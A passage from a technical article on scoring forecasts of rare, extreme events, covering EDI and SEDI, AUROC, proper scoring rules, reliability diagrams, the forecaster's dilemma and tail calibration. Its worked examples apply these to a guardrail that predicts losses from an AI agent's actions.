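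EDS also depends on the base rate. Ferro and Stephenson give an example in which H stays at 0.55 and F at 0.05 while the base rate rises from 10% to 30%. EDS falls from 0.59 to 0.34, although the forecasting system has not changed. The symmetric extreme dependency score, a modified version from 2009 that penalises false alarms, is less affected and falls from 0.59 to 0.56.

Ferro and Stephenson solved this by rewriting EDS as (ln p − ln H)/(ln p + ln H) and replacing p with F. When warnings are as numerous as events and both are rare, F is close to p, so the new score approaches the same limit. They called it the extremal dependence index:

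EDI = (ln F − ln H) / (ln F + ln H)

They also proposed a symmetric version, SEDI, which gives the same result if one swaps the labels "event" and "non-event":

SEDI = ln[F(1 − H) / (H(1 − F))] / ln[FH(1 − F)(1 − H)]

For Finley, ln F is −3.643, ln H is −0.600, ln(1 − F) is −0.027 and ln(1 − H) is −0.796. Adding and subtracting these logarithms gives

EDI = (−3.643 + 0.600) / (−3.643 − 0.600) = 0.72

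SEDI = (−3.643 + 0.600 + 0.027 − 0.796) / (−3.643 − 0.600 − 0.027 − 0.796) = 0.75

Both indices run from −1 to 1, and random warnings score 0. In the example with the changing base rate, they stay fixed at 0.67 and 0.71. For the invented forecaster, EDI barely changes across the three base rates (0.62, 0.60 and 0.60), while the odds ratio grows by a factor of 500.

Before comparing forecasters on either index, Ferro and Stephenson recommend adjusting the warning threshold until there are as many warnings as events. They call this recalibration, but it changes only the number of warnings and does not correct the forecast probabilities. Finley's threshold can't be adjusted because he left no underlying scores. In an earlier paper, Stephenson balanced Finley's table by discarding 49% of the warnings at random, which left 14 hits, 37 false alarms and 37 misses. EDI then falls to 0.54 and SEDI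 to 0.56. These values are probably too low, since a forecaster who could rank the days by risk would have dropped the weakest warnings first.

### How weather forecasters use them

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) adopted SEDI to test its forecasts of extreme temperature, wind and rain. Magnusson, Haiden and Richardson (2014), in *Verification of extreme weather events*, compared forecasts with observations from more than a thousand European weather stations. They defined an extreme as a value above the 98th percentile for that station and month, which occurs about one day in fifty. For each season, they shifted the forecast threshold until misses equalled false alarms and calculated SEDI. Between 2002 and 2013, SEDI improved more for these extremes than for ordinary weather, most clearly in temperature forecasts seven days ahead.

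Because the adjustment removes any tendency to forecast too many or too few extremes, Magnusson and colleagues describe the result as potential skill and report the frequency bias separately. ECMWF's model had been forecasting extreme winds too often, and a 2011 change to how it represented surface roughness markedly reduced the excess, but the adjusted SEDI could not show that improvement. Without the adjustment, however, forecasting too many extremes would have raised SEDI.

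ECMWF also had trouble finding enough extremes. Over most of Europe in November, the 98th percentile of wind speed is only about 8 to 10 metres per second, which poses little danger. Magnusson and colleagues chose it because higher thresholds left too few cases for robust results. They recommended studying individual cases of high-impact events, which usually have return periods of more than ten years.

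More recent work suggests that EDI is also useful for common events. Odak, Perić and Lozuk (2026), in *The Extremal Dependence Index (EDI)*, tested it on theoretical tables and on wind forecasts from two similar versions of a weather model. They reported at the European Meteorological Society's annual meeting in September 2026 that EDI kept some of the known limitations of yes-or-no scores but, to their surprise, assessed quality consistently for both rare and frequent events. A developer could therefore reasonably use EDI to compare a predictor's warnings of $10,000 losses with its warnings of $1 million losses, provided there are enough of each.

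An experiment with an AI weather model shows why extremes are worth scoring separately. *TailWeather* (2026) describes a correction that cut the model's typical wind error by 30–55% in forecasts seven days ahead, but SEDI got worse for every hazard, lead time and test year, by as much as 0.45. The experiment did not establish why.

Readers should also check which formula a paper uses. *Uncovering Insights of Compound Flooding with Data-Driven AI* (2025) reports a score called SEDI, but its formula divides the number of extremes the model caught by the number that occurred, which is a hit rate and doesn't penalize false alarms.

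### What the indices leave out

A forecaster can have a respectable EDI and a very poor hit rate. At a base rate of one in a million, the invented forecaster has an EDI of 0.60 but misses 97% of the events. That is far better than random warnings, which would catch only one event in a million, but the forecaster would still be far too unreliable to guard against catastrophes.

The indices can also obscure large differences in the number of false alarms, so an evaluator needs to see the counts as well. If H is 0.9, cutting F from 1% to 0.01% raises EDI only from 0.96 to 0.98. At a base rate of one in a million, the same change cuts the number of false alarms per hit from about 11,000 to about 110. Ebert and Milne argue that the Peirce score is the only adequate skill score in the literature for rare, severe events, but this change raises it only from 0.89 to 0.90.

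Whether to act on a warning depends on how the cost of acting compares with the loss it would prevent. Of Finley's tornado warnings, 28% came true, and a tornado followed 0.85% of his "no tornado" forecasts. Someone who could prevent a loss L by paying C should have followed his forecasts if C/L was between 0.85% and 28%. Above that range, precautions were never worth taking, and below it, they were worth taking every day. A guardrail against a billion-dollar loss might have a C/L of one in ten million, so its warnings are useful only if the actions it passes cause the loss less often than that. H, F and EDI are not enough to establish this without the base rate.

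The indices also do not measure calibration. Dividing every probability by a hundred leaves the actions in the same order, so an evaluator who flags the highest-rated actions would get the same H, F and EDI. To find such an error, the evaluator has to score the probabilities themselves.

Estimating H also takes a reasonable number of events. The company in the earlier example had 38 losses above $1 million among a million released actions. Suppose it had silently tested a second predictor on those actions, and the predictor had flagged 38 of them, 19 of which led to such losses. H would be 0.5 and EDI would be 0.88. But with so few losses, the true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two-thirds. The corresponding range for EDI, 0.81 to 0.93, looks narrow, but a predictor at the low end would miss twice as many losses as one at the high end.

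With a single loss, the hit rate H can only be 0 or 1. If the predictor warned of it and also raised some false alarms, EDI would be 1, the perfect score. SEDI would be undefined, as it is whenever any cell of the table is empty.

### Guardrails reported by accuracy or AUROC

Guardrail developers often report accuracy, which has the same weakness as Finley's 96.6%. A predictor maximises accuracy by warning only when harm is more likely than not, however severe the harm would be. Catastrophes are rarely that likely, so such a predictor would almost never warn of one.

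Even accuracy and F together don't determine the EDI unless the share of unsafe steps is also known. SafePred's figures for recorded steps from WASP imply an EDI of about 0.60 if one step in ten was unsafe and 0.86 if three in ten were.

Another common measure is AUROC, the area under the curve that plots H against F as the warning threshold varies. It equals the chance that the predictor scores a randomly chosen harmful case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Because AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, it is a fair measure of how well the predictor separates harmful cases from harmless ones, but a poor guide to how often its warnings are right. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), on tools that predict violent reoffending, describes a tool with an AUROC of 0.70. About 70% of its warnings are right if half the people reoffend,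 but about 10% are right if 3% do.

The gap is much larger for very rare harms. Suppose a guardrail has an AUROC of 0.99, and the scores of harmful and harmless actions follow two bell curves of equal width. If the guardrail flags 1% of harmless actions, it catches 83% of harmful ones. At that threshold, with one harmful action in a million, about one warning in 12,000 is correct. If the developer raises the threshold until there is about one false alarm for each actual harm, the guardrail catches 7% of harms.

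AUROC also gives little weight to the low-F part of the curve, which matters most here. A guardrail on a busy system may have to keep F below 0.1%, and that range contributes at most 0.001 to the total area. Two predictors could have almost the same AUROC even if one caught most harms in that range and the other caught none.

Nikolopoulos (2025), in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, simulated events with base rates from one in 100 to one in a million. Thresholds chosen to maximise accuracy or the F1 score drifted towards extremes at which the system always or never warns. The ROC curve depends only on H and F, so rarity alone can't make the area under it (AUROC) approach 1, although Nikolopoulos writes that this happens as events become rarer.

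The paper proposes H/(αF + 1 − α) as a replacement, where α sets the penalty for false alarms. If α is 0.5, raising F from zero to 1% lowers this score by only 1%, although it adds 10,000 false alarms per harm at a base rate of one in a million. Nikolopoulos defends such trade-offs by assuming that missing an event is worse the rarer the event is. That may be true of catastrophes, but a company should estimate directly how bad a miss would be instead of relying on the assumption built into a score.

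The most useful thing a developer can publish is the contingency table for each size of loss, at the threshold the guardrail will use, because readers can calculate any of these scores from it. For losses above $100 million, the company in the example would have no hits and no misses, so H would be 0/0, and the company could report only how often the guardrail raised a false alarm.

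## Scoring probabilities without being misled

An evaluator needs a scoring rule to check whether a predictor's probabilities are too low, because hit rates and EDI can't show this. A scoring rule gives each forecast a penalty based on the stated probability and the outcome. The rule is proper if forecasters minimize their expected penalty by stating the probability they believe, and strictly proper if stating any other probability gives a higher expected penalty.

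Machine-learning researchers seldom report the Brier score or the log score for yes-or-no predictions. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to survey papers from three 2024 conferences. Fewer than 15% of the papers used the Brier score and fewer than 5% used the log score. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of the three conferences.

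### Three proper scores

Let q be the stated probability of harm, and let y be 1 if the harm happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is the squared error, (q − y)². The log score, in nats, is −ln q if the harm happens and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. Lower is better for both. If a predictor gives a 1% chance and the harm happens, its Brier score is 0.98 and its log score is 4.6 nats. If the harm doesn't happen, its Brier score is 0.0001 and its log score is 0.01 nats.

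Some predictors forecast the size of a loss as well. For every amount z, such a predictor gives a probability F(z) that the loss will be no larger than z. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up the Brier scores of all these yes-or-no forecasts:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

Here y is the actual loss, and 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if the loss was no larger than z and 0 otherwise. The CRPS is in the same unit as the loss, such as dollars. If the predictor assigns all probability to a single amount, the CRPS is the absolute difference between that amount and the actual loss.

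### What a hundredfold error costs

Suppose the true chance of a harm is one in 10,000 and the predictor says one in a million. When the truth is p and the forecast is q, the error adds these amounts to the expected scores:

Brier: (q − p)² ≈ 0.00000001

Log: p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] ≈ 0.00036 nats

Both numbers are small, but they should be compared with the scores of a perfect forecast. A perfect forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.0001, which the hundredfold error worsens by only 0.01%. Its expected log score is 0.00102 nats, which the error worsens by 35%.

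The CRPS has the same weakness as the Brier score. If the harm is a loss of exactly $1 billion, the predictor's expected loss is $99,000 too low per action, but this error raises its expected CRPS by only $9.80, from about $100,000.

The choice of score matters most when an evaluator averages over common and rare harms together. Predicting 31% when the true probability is 30% adds 0.0001 to the expected Brier score, about as much as 10,000 of the hundredfold errors. It adds 0.00024 nats to the expected log score, less than a single hundredfold error does. An average Brier score therefore measures almost entirely how well the predictor handles common harms.

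Flores and colleagues explain the difference in terms of decisions. A guardrail's regret at a given threshold is the extra loss from its decisions compared with perfect foresight. Up to a constant, the Brier score averages this regret evenly over all thresholds between 0 and 1, so thresholds below one in 1,000 get only 0.1% of the weight. The log score spreads its weight evenly over the log-odds of the threshold, so thresholds between one in ten million and one in a million count almost as much as those between 1% and 10%. A guardrail against billion-dollar losses may well have a threshold in that lower range.

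The log score also measures evidence, because the difference between two predictors' total log scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between them. In the company's year of forecasts, the predictor's probabilities implied 20 losses above $1 million, and there were 38. A rival that doubled every probability would lose about 20 nats for implying 40 losses, but it would gain ln 2, or 0.69 nats, on each of the 38 that happened. Its total would be 6.3 nats better, which favours the doubled forecasts by about 570 to 1. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) connects this to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which says that if one of two fixed forecasts is correct, no test with the same rate of false rejections is more likely to identify it than a test based on the likelihood ratio.

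### What clipping does

If a predictor gives a harm zero probability and the harm happens, the log score is infinite. Evaluators often avoid this by clipping probabilities at a floor, as Bengio and colleagues do in their guardrail.

With a floor of one in a million, a predictor that gave a harm a one-in-ten-billion chance receives a penalty of 13.8 nats when the harm happens, instead of 23.0. Two predictors that differ only below the floor get identical scores. Flores and colleagues show that the clipped log score averages regret only over decision thresholds inside the clipping range. A score with this floor therefore can't help a company choose a predictor for a guardrail whose threshold is one in ten million.

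Clipping can also hide or create miscalibration. If the company's forecasts for losses above $100 million were all one in 5 million, raising them to one in a million would increase the expected number of losses from 0.2 to 1. An evaluator should set the floor far below the guardrail's threshold, and report how many forecasts the floor changed and how many of the corresponding actions ended in harm. An infinite penalty is fair if the predictor assigned zero probability to a harm that then occurred and the guardrail relied on that forecast.

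### Reliability diagrams for tiny probabilities

A reliability diagram shows where a predictor's errors are, which a single score doesn't. It plots how often the event happened against the predicted probability, so a calibrated predictor's points lie close to the diagonal. The usual version sorts forecasts into ten equal bins between 0 and 100%, which would put all the company's forecasts for large losses in the lowest bin. Logarithmic axes spread out small probabilities, so the step from one in a million to one in 100,000 is as long as the step from 1% to 10%.

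The evaluator should choose the bins so that each has enough expected events, however many actions that takes. Suppose the company sorts its million actions by their forecast of a loss above $1 million and cuts the list into four groups, each with five implied losses:

| Average forecast | Actions | Losses implied | Losses observed | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 180,000 | 900,000 | 5 | 17 | 1 in 53,000 |
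| 1 in 14,000 | 70,000 | 5 | 10 | 1 in 7,000 |
| 1 in 4,000 | 20,000 | 5 | 5 | 1 in 4,000 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 10,000 | 5 | 6 | 1 in 1,700 |

A consistency bar shows how far a point could fall from the diagonal by chance if the forecasts were calibrated. When five losses are expected, the count falls between 1 and 10 at least 95% of the time, so each bar runs from a fifth of the forecast to twice the forecast. The 17 losses in the top row are far outside that range. The forecasts were about right for the actions rated risky, but the actions rated safest led to more than three times as many losses as forecast. With only one expected loss in a group, the bar would run from zero to three times the forecast, and an error of that size could easily go unnoticed.

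A group with no losses can't be plotted on a logarithmic axis, because the axis never reaches zero. The evaluator can instead draw an arrow pointing down from the 95% upper bound on the group's loss rate. For losses above $100 million, the company's data for the whole year produce a single arrow, starting at one in 333,000.

These groups also show that the choice of score can change which forecasts rate better. If every action had its group's average forecast, doubling all the probabilities would still improve the log score by 6.3 nats. But the total Brier score would get slightly worse, rising from 37.994 to 37.996, because the Brier score gives more weight than the log score does to the riskier actions, where the original forecasts were nearly right.

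A reliability diagram can look very different depending on the bins. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) plots 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 equal bins and gets drastically different diagrams. The paper's alternative, CORP, determines the bins from the data, assuming only that the true frequency never falls as the forecast rises. It uses isotonic regression, which orders the cases by forecast and merges neighbouring groups wherever the observed frequency falls. If five cases in order have the outcomes 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, it merges the third and fourth, and the estimated frequencies become 0, 0, ½, ½, 1.

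To draw consistency bands, the evaluator repeatedly simulates outcomes as if the forecasts were calibrated, redraws the curve each time and marks the range that contains, say, 90% of the results. The bands assume independent or at least exchangeable cases, so they are too narrow if losses come in clusters.

CORP removes the arbitrary choice of bins, but it can't make up for a shortage of observed losses. It estimates zero risk for every action with a lower predicted probability than all the actions that ended in a loss. With a single loss in a million actions, the curve has at most two levels.

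Dimitriadis and colleagues also use the recalibrated forecasts to split a score into three parts. Uncertainty is the score for giving every case the base rate, discrimination is the improvement that recalibrated forecasts make on that, and miscalibration is what the predictor loses by not being recalibrated. For the company's four groups, the total log score is

408.3 = 424.8 (uncertainty) − 27.3 (discrimination) + 10.8 (miscalibration).

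The group rated safest accounts for 8.8 of the 10.8 nats of miscalibration. With four groups, even a calibrated predictor would show about 2 nats by chance. The miscalibration part of the Brier score is 0.0006 out of about 38, which a reader could easily dismiss.

### The forecaster's dilemma

After a disaster, people tend to ask whether anyone predicted it. If evaluators judge forecasts only on disasters that happened, always predicting disaster becomes a good strategy. Lerch and colleagues call this the "forecaster's dilemma".

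The table compares three predictors on the earlier example of 10,000 actions, of which 100 end in harm. The first is the calibrated predictor that gave the riskier actions a 9.1% chance of harm and the rest 0.1%. The second is the one that gave every action the base rate of 1%, and the third is an alarmist predictor that gives every action 90%.

| Predictor | Average log score, all 10,000 actions | Average log score, the 100 harms only | Harms rated above 50% |
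|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.038 | 2.80 | 0 |
| Base rate | 0.056 | 4.61 | 0 |
| Alarmist | 2.28 | 0.11 | 100 |

The calibrated predictor scores best over all the actions, and the alarmist scores worst by far. The alarmist appears excellent when scored only on the harmful actions, although its predictions would give a guardrail no information.

The same reversal happens with real forecasts. Lerch and colleagues compared four models of US economic growth between 1985 and 2011. A model with changing parameters had the best average scores over all quarters, but a simpler one scored better when they counted only the quarters with very low growth. When they scored inflation forecasts only for quarters of high inflation, all four models appeared to predict inflation better a year ahead than in the current quarter, which is implausible.

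Forecasters can face severe consequences. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for not warning the public before the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. The Supreme Court acquitted the scientists three years later.

An incident review that checks only whether the predictor predicted the incident has the same flaw. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes a milder case, in which a shop runs out of strawberries by midday and managers check whether the forecast anticipated the high demand. Even a calibrated forecast will tend to look too low if they check it only on days when stock ran out. If a company chose its predictors this way, developers would have a reason to exaggerate every risk, since nobody would examine the false alarms.

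Grouping cases by forecast avoids this bias. Suppose the company investigates one of the six losses in the bottom row of the reliability table. The predictor had given that action about a one in 2,000 chance of a loss, so the reviewers might conclude that it had missed the danger. But it gave similar forecasts to 10,000 actions, which implied five losses, so the six that happened are no evidence of a fault. A loss from the top row might look much the same in a review, but comparing it with the results of similar forecasts would reveal a serious problem. Reviews of single incidents are still useful for finding causes, such as information that the predictor should have received.

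### Threshold-weighted scores

An evaluator may still want a score that concentrates on large losses. Multiplying each case's score by a weight that depends on the actual loss makes the score improper. If only disasters count, for example, a forecaster scores best by always forecasting disaster with certainty.

The threshold-weighted CRPS puts the weight on the amount z instead:

twCRPS = ∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

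If w(z) is 1 above $1 million and 0 below, the score adds up the Brier scores only for amounts above $1 million. It still includes every action, so a predictor scores worse if it gives a harmless action a high chance of a large loss. The censored likelihood adapts the log score in a similar way. It uses only the predicted probability of staying below the threshold when the outcome is below it, and adds the forecast of the outcome's size to the predicted probability of exceeding the threshold when the outcome is above it.

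Lerch and colleagues tested these scores in a simulation with a perfect forecaster and an "extremist" who added a large constant to every forecast. On the largest 5% of outcomes alone, the extremist had the better average CRPS, 0.79 against 0.96. With a threshold-weighted CRPS over all outcomes, the perfect forecaster had the better score, 0.018 against 0.575. But a forecaster who always gave the long-run distribution scored 0.019, almost as well as the perfect one.

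Weighting removes the perverse incentives but adds no information about the tail. In simulations, Lerch and colleagues found that weighted scores were often no better than the ordinary log score at identifying the better forecast. When no outcome passes the threshold, a weighted score favours whichever forecast has the lighter tail. In one experiment, they drew 100 outcomes from a heavy-tailed distribution. As they raised the threshold, tests with two of the weighted scores increasingly favoured a light-tailed forecast over a better one.

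For the company's forecasts of losses above $100 million, the predictor's total log score is 0.2 nats if no such loss occurs. A rival that assigned a tenth of each probability would get a better (lower) score of 0.02, whatever the true risk was.

### What no proper score can guarantee

Even unlimited data doesn't fully solve the problem. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) proved in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that a forecast with the wrong tail can still have an expected score arbitrarily close to the best possible.

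Their theorem compares how quickly the chance of exceeding an amount falls as the amount grows. For two distributions with no upper limit, divide the first's chance of exceeding an amount by the second's. If this ratio grows without bound as the amount grows, the first has a heavier tail. If it settles at a positive, finite number, the two are tail equivalent. Let G be the true distribution, and let S be a proper score with finite expected values. Suppose the permitted forecasts include all mixtures of one another and at least one forecast with a heavier tail than G. Then for every ε > 0, some permitted forecast is not tail equivalent to G but has an expected score within ε of G's.

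The proof mixes a tiny share λ of the heavier-tailed distribution into the true distribution. As λ shrinks, the expected score approaches the best possible value, but for any λ above zero, the heavier-tailed distribution eventually dominates the tail.

For example, suppose every loss is at least $10,000, and the chance that a loss exceeds x times that amount is 1/x². A heavier-tailed alternative puts that chance at 1/x. A forecast that gives the alternative a weight of 1/10,000, and the true distribution the rest, overstates the chance of a loss above $100 million by a factor of 2, and above $10 billion by a factor of 101. Its expected log score is worse than the true distribution's by at most 0.0001 nats per loss. At the company's rate of about 2,000 losses a year, it would take at least 15 years on average to accumulate evidence of 20 to 1 against this forecast.

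A tail that is too light is a more dangerous error than one that is too heavy, which makes a guardrail too cautious. *Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions* (Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues, 2019) gives a construction for the CRPS and its weighted versions that also covers tails that are too light. The construction keeps the true distribution up to a high threshold and replaces everything above it.

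Suppose the true chance of a loss above $100 million is one in 5 million per action, and the chance of exceeding a larger amount falls with the square of that amount. A predictor might be exactly right up to $100 million but assign zero probability to larger losses. Over a million actions, it would underestimate expected losses by $20 million, but its total expected CRPS would be only $1.33 worse.

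An evaluator can score forecasts of a loss above $100 million like any other yes-or-no forecasts, provided there are enough losses. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) therefore summarises the theorem too broadly when it says that proper scoring rules cannot assess tail properties, if those properties include the chance of passing a fixed amount. Brehmer and Strokorb note that high quantiles, such as the loss that only one action in 10,000 exceeds, also have suitable scores. So does expected shortfall, the average loss beyond such a quantile, if the forecaster reports both numbers. A strictly proper score still gives the true distribution the best expected value, and it can rank two particular predictors. But it can't guarantee that every forecast with the wrong tail will score worse by some minimum margin, so a nearly perfect score is no assurance about losses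 larger than any on record.

Using several scores at once doesn't provide a useful margin either. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) considers a set of proper scores in which every forecast with a heavier tail than the truth G loses to G by at least some fixed margin on at least one score. The paper proves that if any of those heavier-tailed distributions were the truth instead, the penalties for forecasting G would have no upper limit across the set. For scores like the CRPS, swapping the forecast and the truth leaves the penalty unchanged, so every forecast with too heavy a tail gets an infinite worst-case penalty, a result Allen and colleagues call "all or nothing". Such a set might separate right tails from wrong ones, but it couldn't show which of two imperfect predictors was closer. They propose checking tail calibration directly.

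The problem also affects training. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) warns that a model trained on a weighted score may still have a miscalibrated tail, and suggests adding a separate penalty for tail miscalibration.

### Looking beyond the average score

Taillardat and colleagues responded to these limits by studying the whole distribution of CRPS values instead of their average. They compare forecasts with climatology, which forecasts the same long-run distribution every day. Climatology's largest CRPS values follow a known shape from extreme value theory, the statistics of very large observations. If a forecaster has useful information about extremes, its largest CRPS values should depart from that shape. Their index measures this departure, with climatology at 0 and higher values for more informative forecasts.

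In a simulation with a million forecasts, the index ranked the calibrated forecasters correctly as the threshold rose, with the ideal forecaster first. But it gave forecasters who exaggerated every risk higher values than the ideal one. The index is therefore valid only for forecasts already known to be calibrated, and calibration is what an evaluator of a consequence predictor is trying to establish. Taillardat and colleagues also conjecture, but do not prove, that the index ranks calibrated forecasts correctly.

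Bladt and Øhlenschlæger (2026), in *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference*, keep the average score but change the data it uses. They take the k largest losses, divide each by the (k+1)th largest, and score the ratios against the tail that each model implies. The (k+1)th largest loss acts as a threshold that rises as the sample grows, so the score depends increasingly on the tail alone. They prove that with enough data, this method identifies the correct rate at which a heavy tail falls, which a weighted score with a fixed threshold is not guaranteed to do.

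The method assumes independent losses from a single heavy-tailed distribution, whereas a consequence predictor gives a different distribution for each action. When Bladt and Øhlenschlæger ranked five models of American car-injury claims, one way of splitting the policyholders produced a different ranking from the full data. Dividing losses by the threshold also removes all information about how often they exceed it. Two predictors that predict the same relative sizes for the largest losses would get the same score, even if one assigned those losses a hundredth of the probability.

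## Checking frequency and severity when harm has a size

A predictor that forecasts the size of a loss can be wrong about how often large losses happen, about how large they are, or about both. The tail calibration of Allen and colleagues tests the two separately. If Y is the loss and t is a high threshold, the chance of exceeding t by more than x is

P(Y > t + x) = P(Y > t) × P(Y > t + x | Y > t).

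The first factor is how often losses exceed the threshold, and the second is how severe those losses are. A tail-calibrated predictor gets both right in the limit as the threshold rises. In practice, an evaluator checks several finite thresholds.

### How often losses pass the threshold

With Fᵢ(t) again as the forecast probability that action i's loss is no larger than t, the occurrence ratio is

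(number of losses above t) / Σ(1 − Fᵢ(t)),

where the sum covers every action, including those that caused no loss. A ratio above 1 means that the predictor forecast too few losses. The evaluator calculates it at a series of rising thresholds and plots it against the threshold, with an interval around each point.

In the company's year of forecasts, the ratio of actual to predicted losses above $10,000 is 2,040/2,000, or 1.02. The exact Poisson interval puts the long-run ratio between about 0.98 and 1.06, so these forecasts were accurate to within a few percent. For losses above $1 million, the ratio is 38/20, or 1.9, with an interval from about 1.3 to 2.6. If the forecasts were calibrated, 38 or more such losses would occur in only about one year in 4,600.

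Losses above $1 million are such a small share of the total that underpredicting them barely changes the $10,000 ratio. The company had 18 more of them than the forecasts implied, which raised the $10,000 ratio by less than 0.01.

These intervals assume independent losses. If the 38 losses came from 19 incidents that each caused two, the interval would widen to about 1.1 to 3.0, which still excludes 1.

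Plotting several thresholds also shows whether the error grows as events become more extreme. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, calculated occurrence ratios for three-day forecasts of extreme heat over land. ECMWF's physics-based forecasts had a ratio of 1.14 at the 90th percentile of local temperatures and 1.48 for temperatures above the local record, so they underpredicted record heat by more. A standard statistical correction made the forecasts overpredict heat instead, with ratios of 0.89 and 0.72 at the same two thresholds. The ratio for Google's AI model WeatherNext 2 stayed close to 1 at every threshold and was about 0.97 for records.

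### How severe the losses are

The severity test uses the probability integral transform, or PIT, which is the probability the predictor gave to an outcome no larger than the one that happened. If a predictor gave a 70% chance that a loss would be at most $5,000, and the loss was $5,000, the PIT is 0.7. A calibrated predictor's PITs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a tenth of them fall below 0.1 and half below 0.5.

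The excess PIT applies the same idea to the part of the forecast above the threshold. For a loss y that exceeds t, it is

z = (F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)).

Suppose that in the company's forecasts, the chance of a loss exceeding an amount halves each time the amount doubles. That fits the average forecasts of 1 in 500, 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 5 million at the three levels. If an action causes a loss of $4 million, the forecast chance of exceeding $4 million was a quarter of the chance of exceeding $1 million, so z is 0.75 with the threshold at $1 million.

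The evaluator calculates z for every loss above the threshold and plots the share of z values at or below u against u, for u from 0 to 1. If the forecast severities are right, the curve follows the diagonal. If too many values are near 1, the curve sags below it, which means the losses were worse than forecast and the predictor's tail is too light. A curve above the diagonal means the tail is too heavy.

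Comparing the amounts directly would be less informative. Under almost any heavy-tailed forecast, a loss above $100 million is practically certain to exceed that amount by more than $10,000, so very different forecasts would give nearly the same probability.

The threshold matters for this test too. The company's forecasts imply that 1% of losses above $10,000 also pass $1 million, but 38 of the 2,040 did, or 1.9%. On a plot with the threshold at $10,000, this error is a gap of only 0.009 in the top right corner. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the curve and the diagonal, and with that many losses it rejects calibration only if the gap is at least about 0.03. An evaluator would probably miss the error without raising the threshold.

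Only 38 losses exceed $1 million, so the observed curve must be about 0.22 from the diagonal for the test to reject the predictor. If the true chance of exceeding an amount fell only with the three-quarters power of the amount, the predictor would understate threefold the chance that a loss above $1 million also exceeds $100 million. The test would usually miss this error, because the true curve would be at most 0.11 from the diagonal.

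### Why neither test is enough alone

Suppose 20 of the company's 38 largest losses exceeded $2 million, 9 exceeded $4 million and 4 exceeded $10 million. For 38 losses, the forecasts imply 19, 9.5 and 3.8. The predictor would pass the severity test at $1 million even though losses above $1 million were nearly twice as frequent as it forecast. This is because the excess PIT divides by the forecast chance of exceeding the threshold, so an error that multiplies all the tail probabilities by the same factor cancels out.

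Allen and colleagues describe the opposite failure, a "misinformed forecaster" who gets the frequency right on average but has the wrong information about each case. In a simplified version, an agent's losses are exponentially distributed, with a mean of $10,000 for half of its actions and $100,000 for the other half. The forecaster knows the two distributions but assigns them to actions by tossing a coin. The average forecast chance of a loss above $300,000 is about 2.5%, which matches the true frequency, as it does at every other threshold.

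But nearly all the losses above $300,000 come from the riskier actions, and half of those actions have the forecast meant for the safer ones. Under that forecast, losses above $300,000 should exceed it by $10,000 on average, but the true average is $100,000. So nearly a third of the excess PITs are above 0.99, when only 1% should be. In the original example, risk varies continuously, and the mismatch grows with the threshold until almost every excess PIT is close to 1.

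The combined ratio puts both tests in one plot:

R(u) = (number of losses above t with z ≤ u) / Σ(1 − Fᵢ(t)).

At u = 1 the curve equals the occurrence ratio. If the predictor is tail calibrated, the curve follows the diagonal at high thresholds. For the company's losses above $1 million, it would be a nearly straight line that rises to 1.9. When a curve differs from the diagonal, the evaluator needs the two separate plots to find out why. A curve below the diagonal could mean that fewer losses than forecast passed the threshold, or that the losses that passed it were larger than forecast.

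*Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* explains that errors in frequency and severity can also partly cancel. If the occurrence ratio is 1.25 and only 40% of the excess PITs are below 0.5, the combined ratio at 0.5 is 1.25 × 0.4, or 0.5, which is exactly on the diagonal even though losses were both more frequent and more severe than forecast. The problem is visible only at the end of the curve, which reaches 1.25 instead of 1. The paper's alternative multiplies the occurrence ratio by the quantiles of the excess PITs. If their median is 0.6, this gives 1.25 × 0.6, or 0.75, and the errors reinforce each other. But this method can still hide errors when losses are more frequent and less severe than forecast, so an evaluator should also publish separate plots for frequency and severity.

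### Calibrated overall but wrong in the tail

Passing the ordinary PIT check doesn't guarantee tail calibration. In one of Allen and colleagues' examples, every loss is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and $1 million. The forecaster tosses a coin and predicts an even spread, either from zero to a $2 million loss or from a $1 million gain to a $1 million loss.

For a loss of y million dollars, the PIT is y/2 under the first forecast and (1 + y)/2 under the second. The first forecast's PITs are spread evenly from 0 to 0.5 and the second's from 0.5 to 1, so together they pass the check perfectly. But on average the forecasts give a 30% chance of a loss above $900,000 and a 25.5% chance of one above $990,000, when the true chances are 10% and 1%. The occurrence ratio falls from 0.33 to 0.04 between these thresholds and continues towards zero as the threshold rises.

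A predictor can also be tail calibrated but wrong about ordinary losses, so evaluators need both checks. A stronger property, auto-calibration, covers both. It requires outcomes to match the forecast among all cases that received that same forecast, but Allen and colleagues note that it is hard to check with plots.

### Averages that hide differences between situations

Climatology, which gives every case the same long-run forecast, can pass both tail tests. Allen and colleagues simulated a million cases in which a hidden variable set each case's risk. Climatology and an ideal forecaster who knew the variable were both tail calibrated. When the researchers sorted the cases into three groups by that variable, the ideal forecaster passed in every group, but climatology clearly failed.

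In the simplified example above, climatology would give every action a 2.5% chance of a loss above $300,000. The true chance is 5% for the riskier actions and almost zero for the rest, so the occurrence ratio is 2 for the first group and almost 0 for the second.

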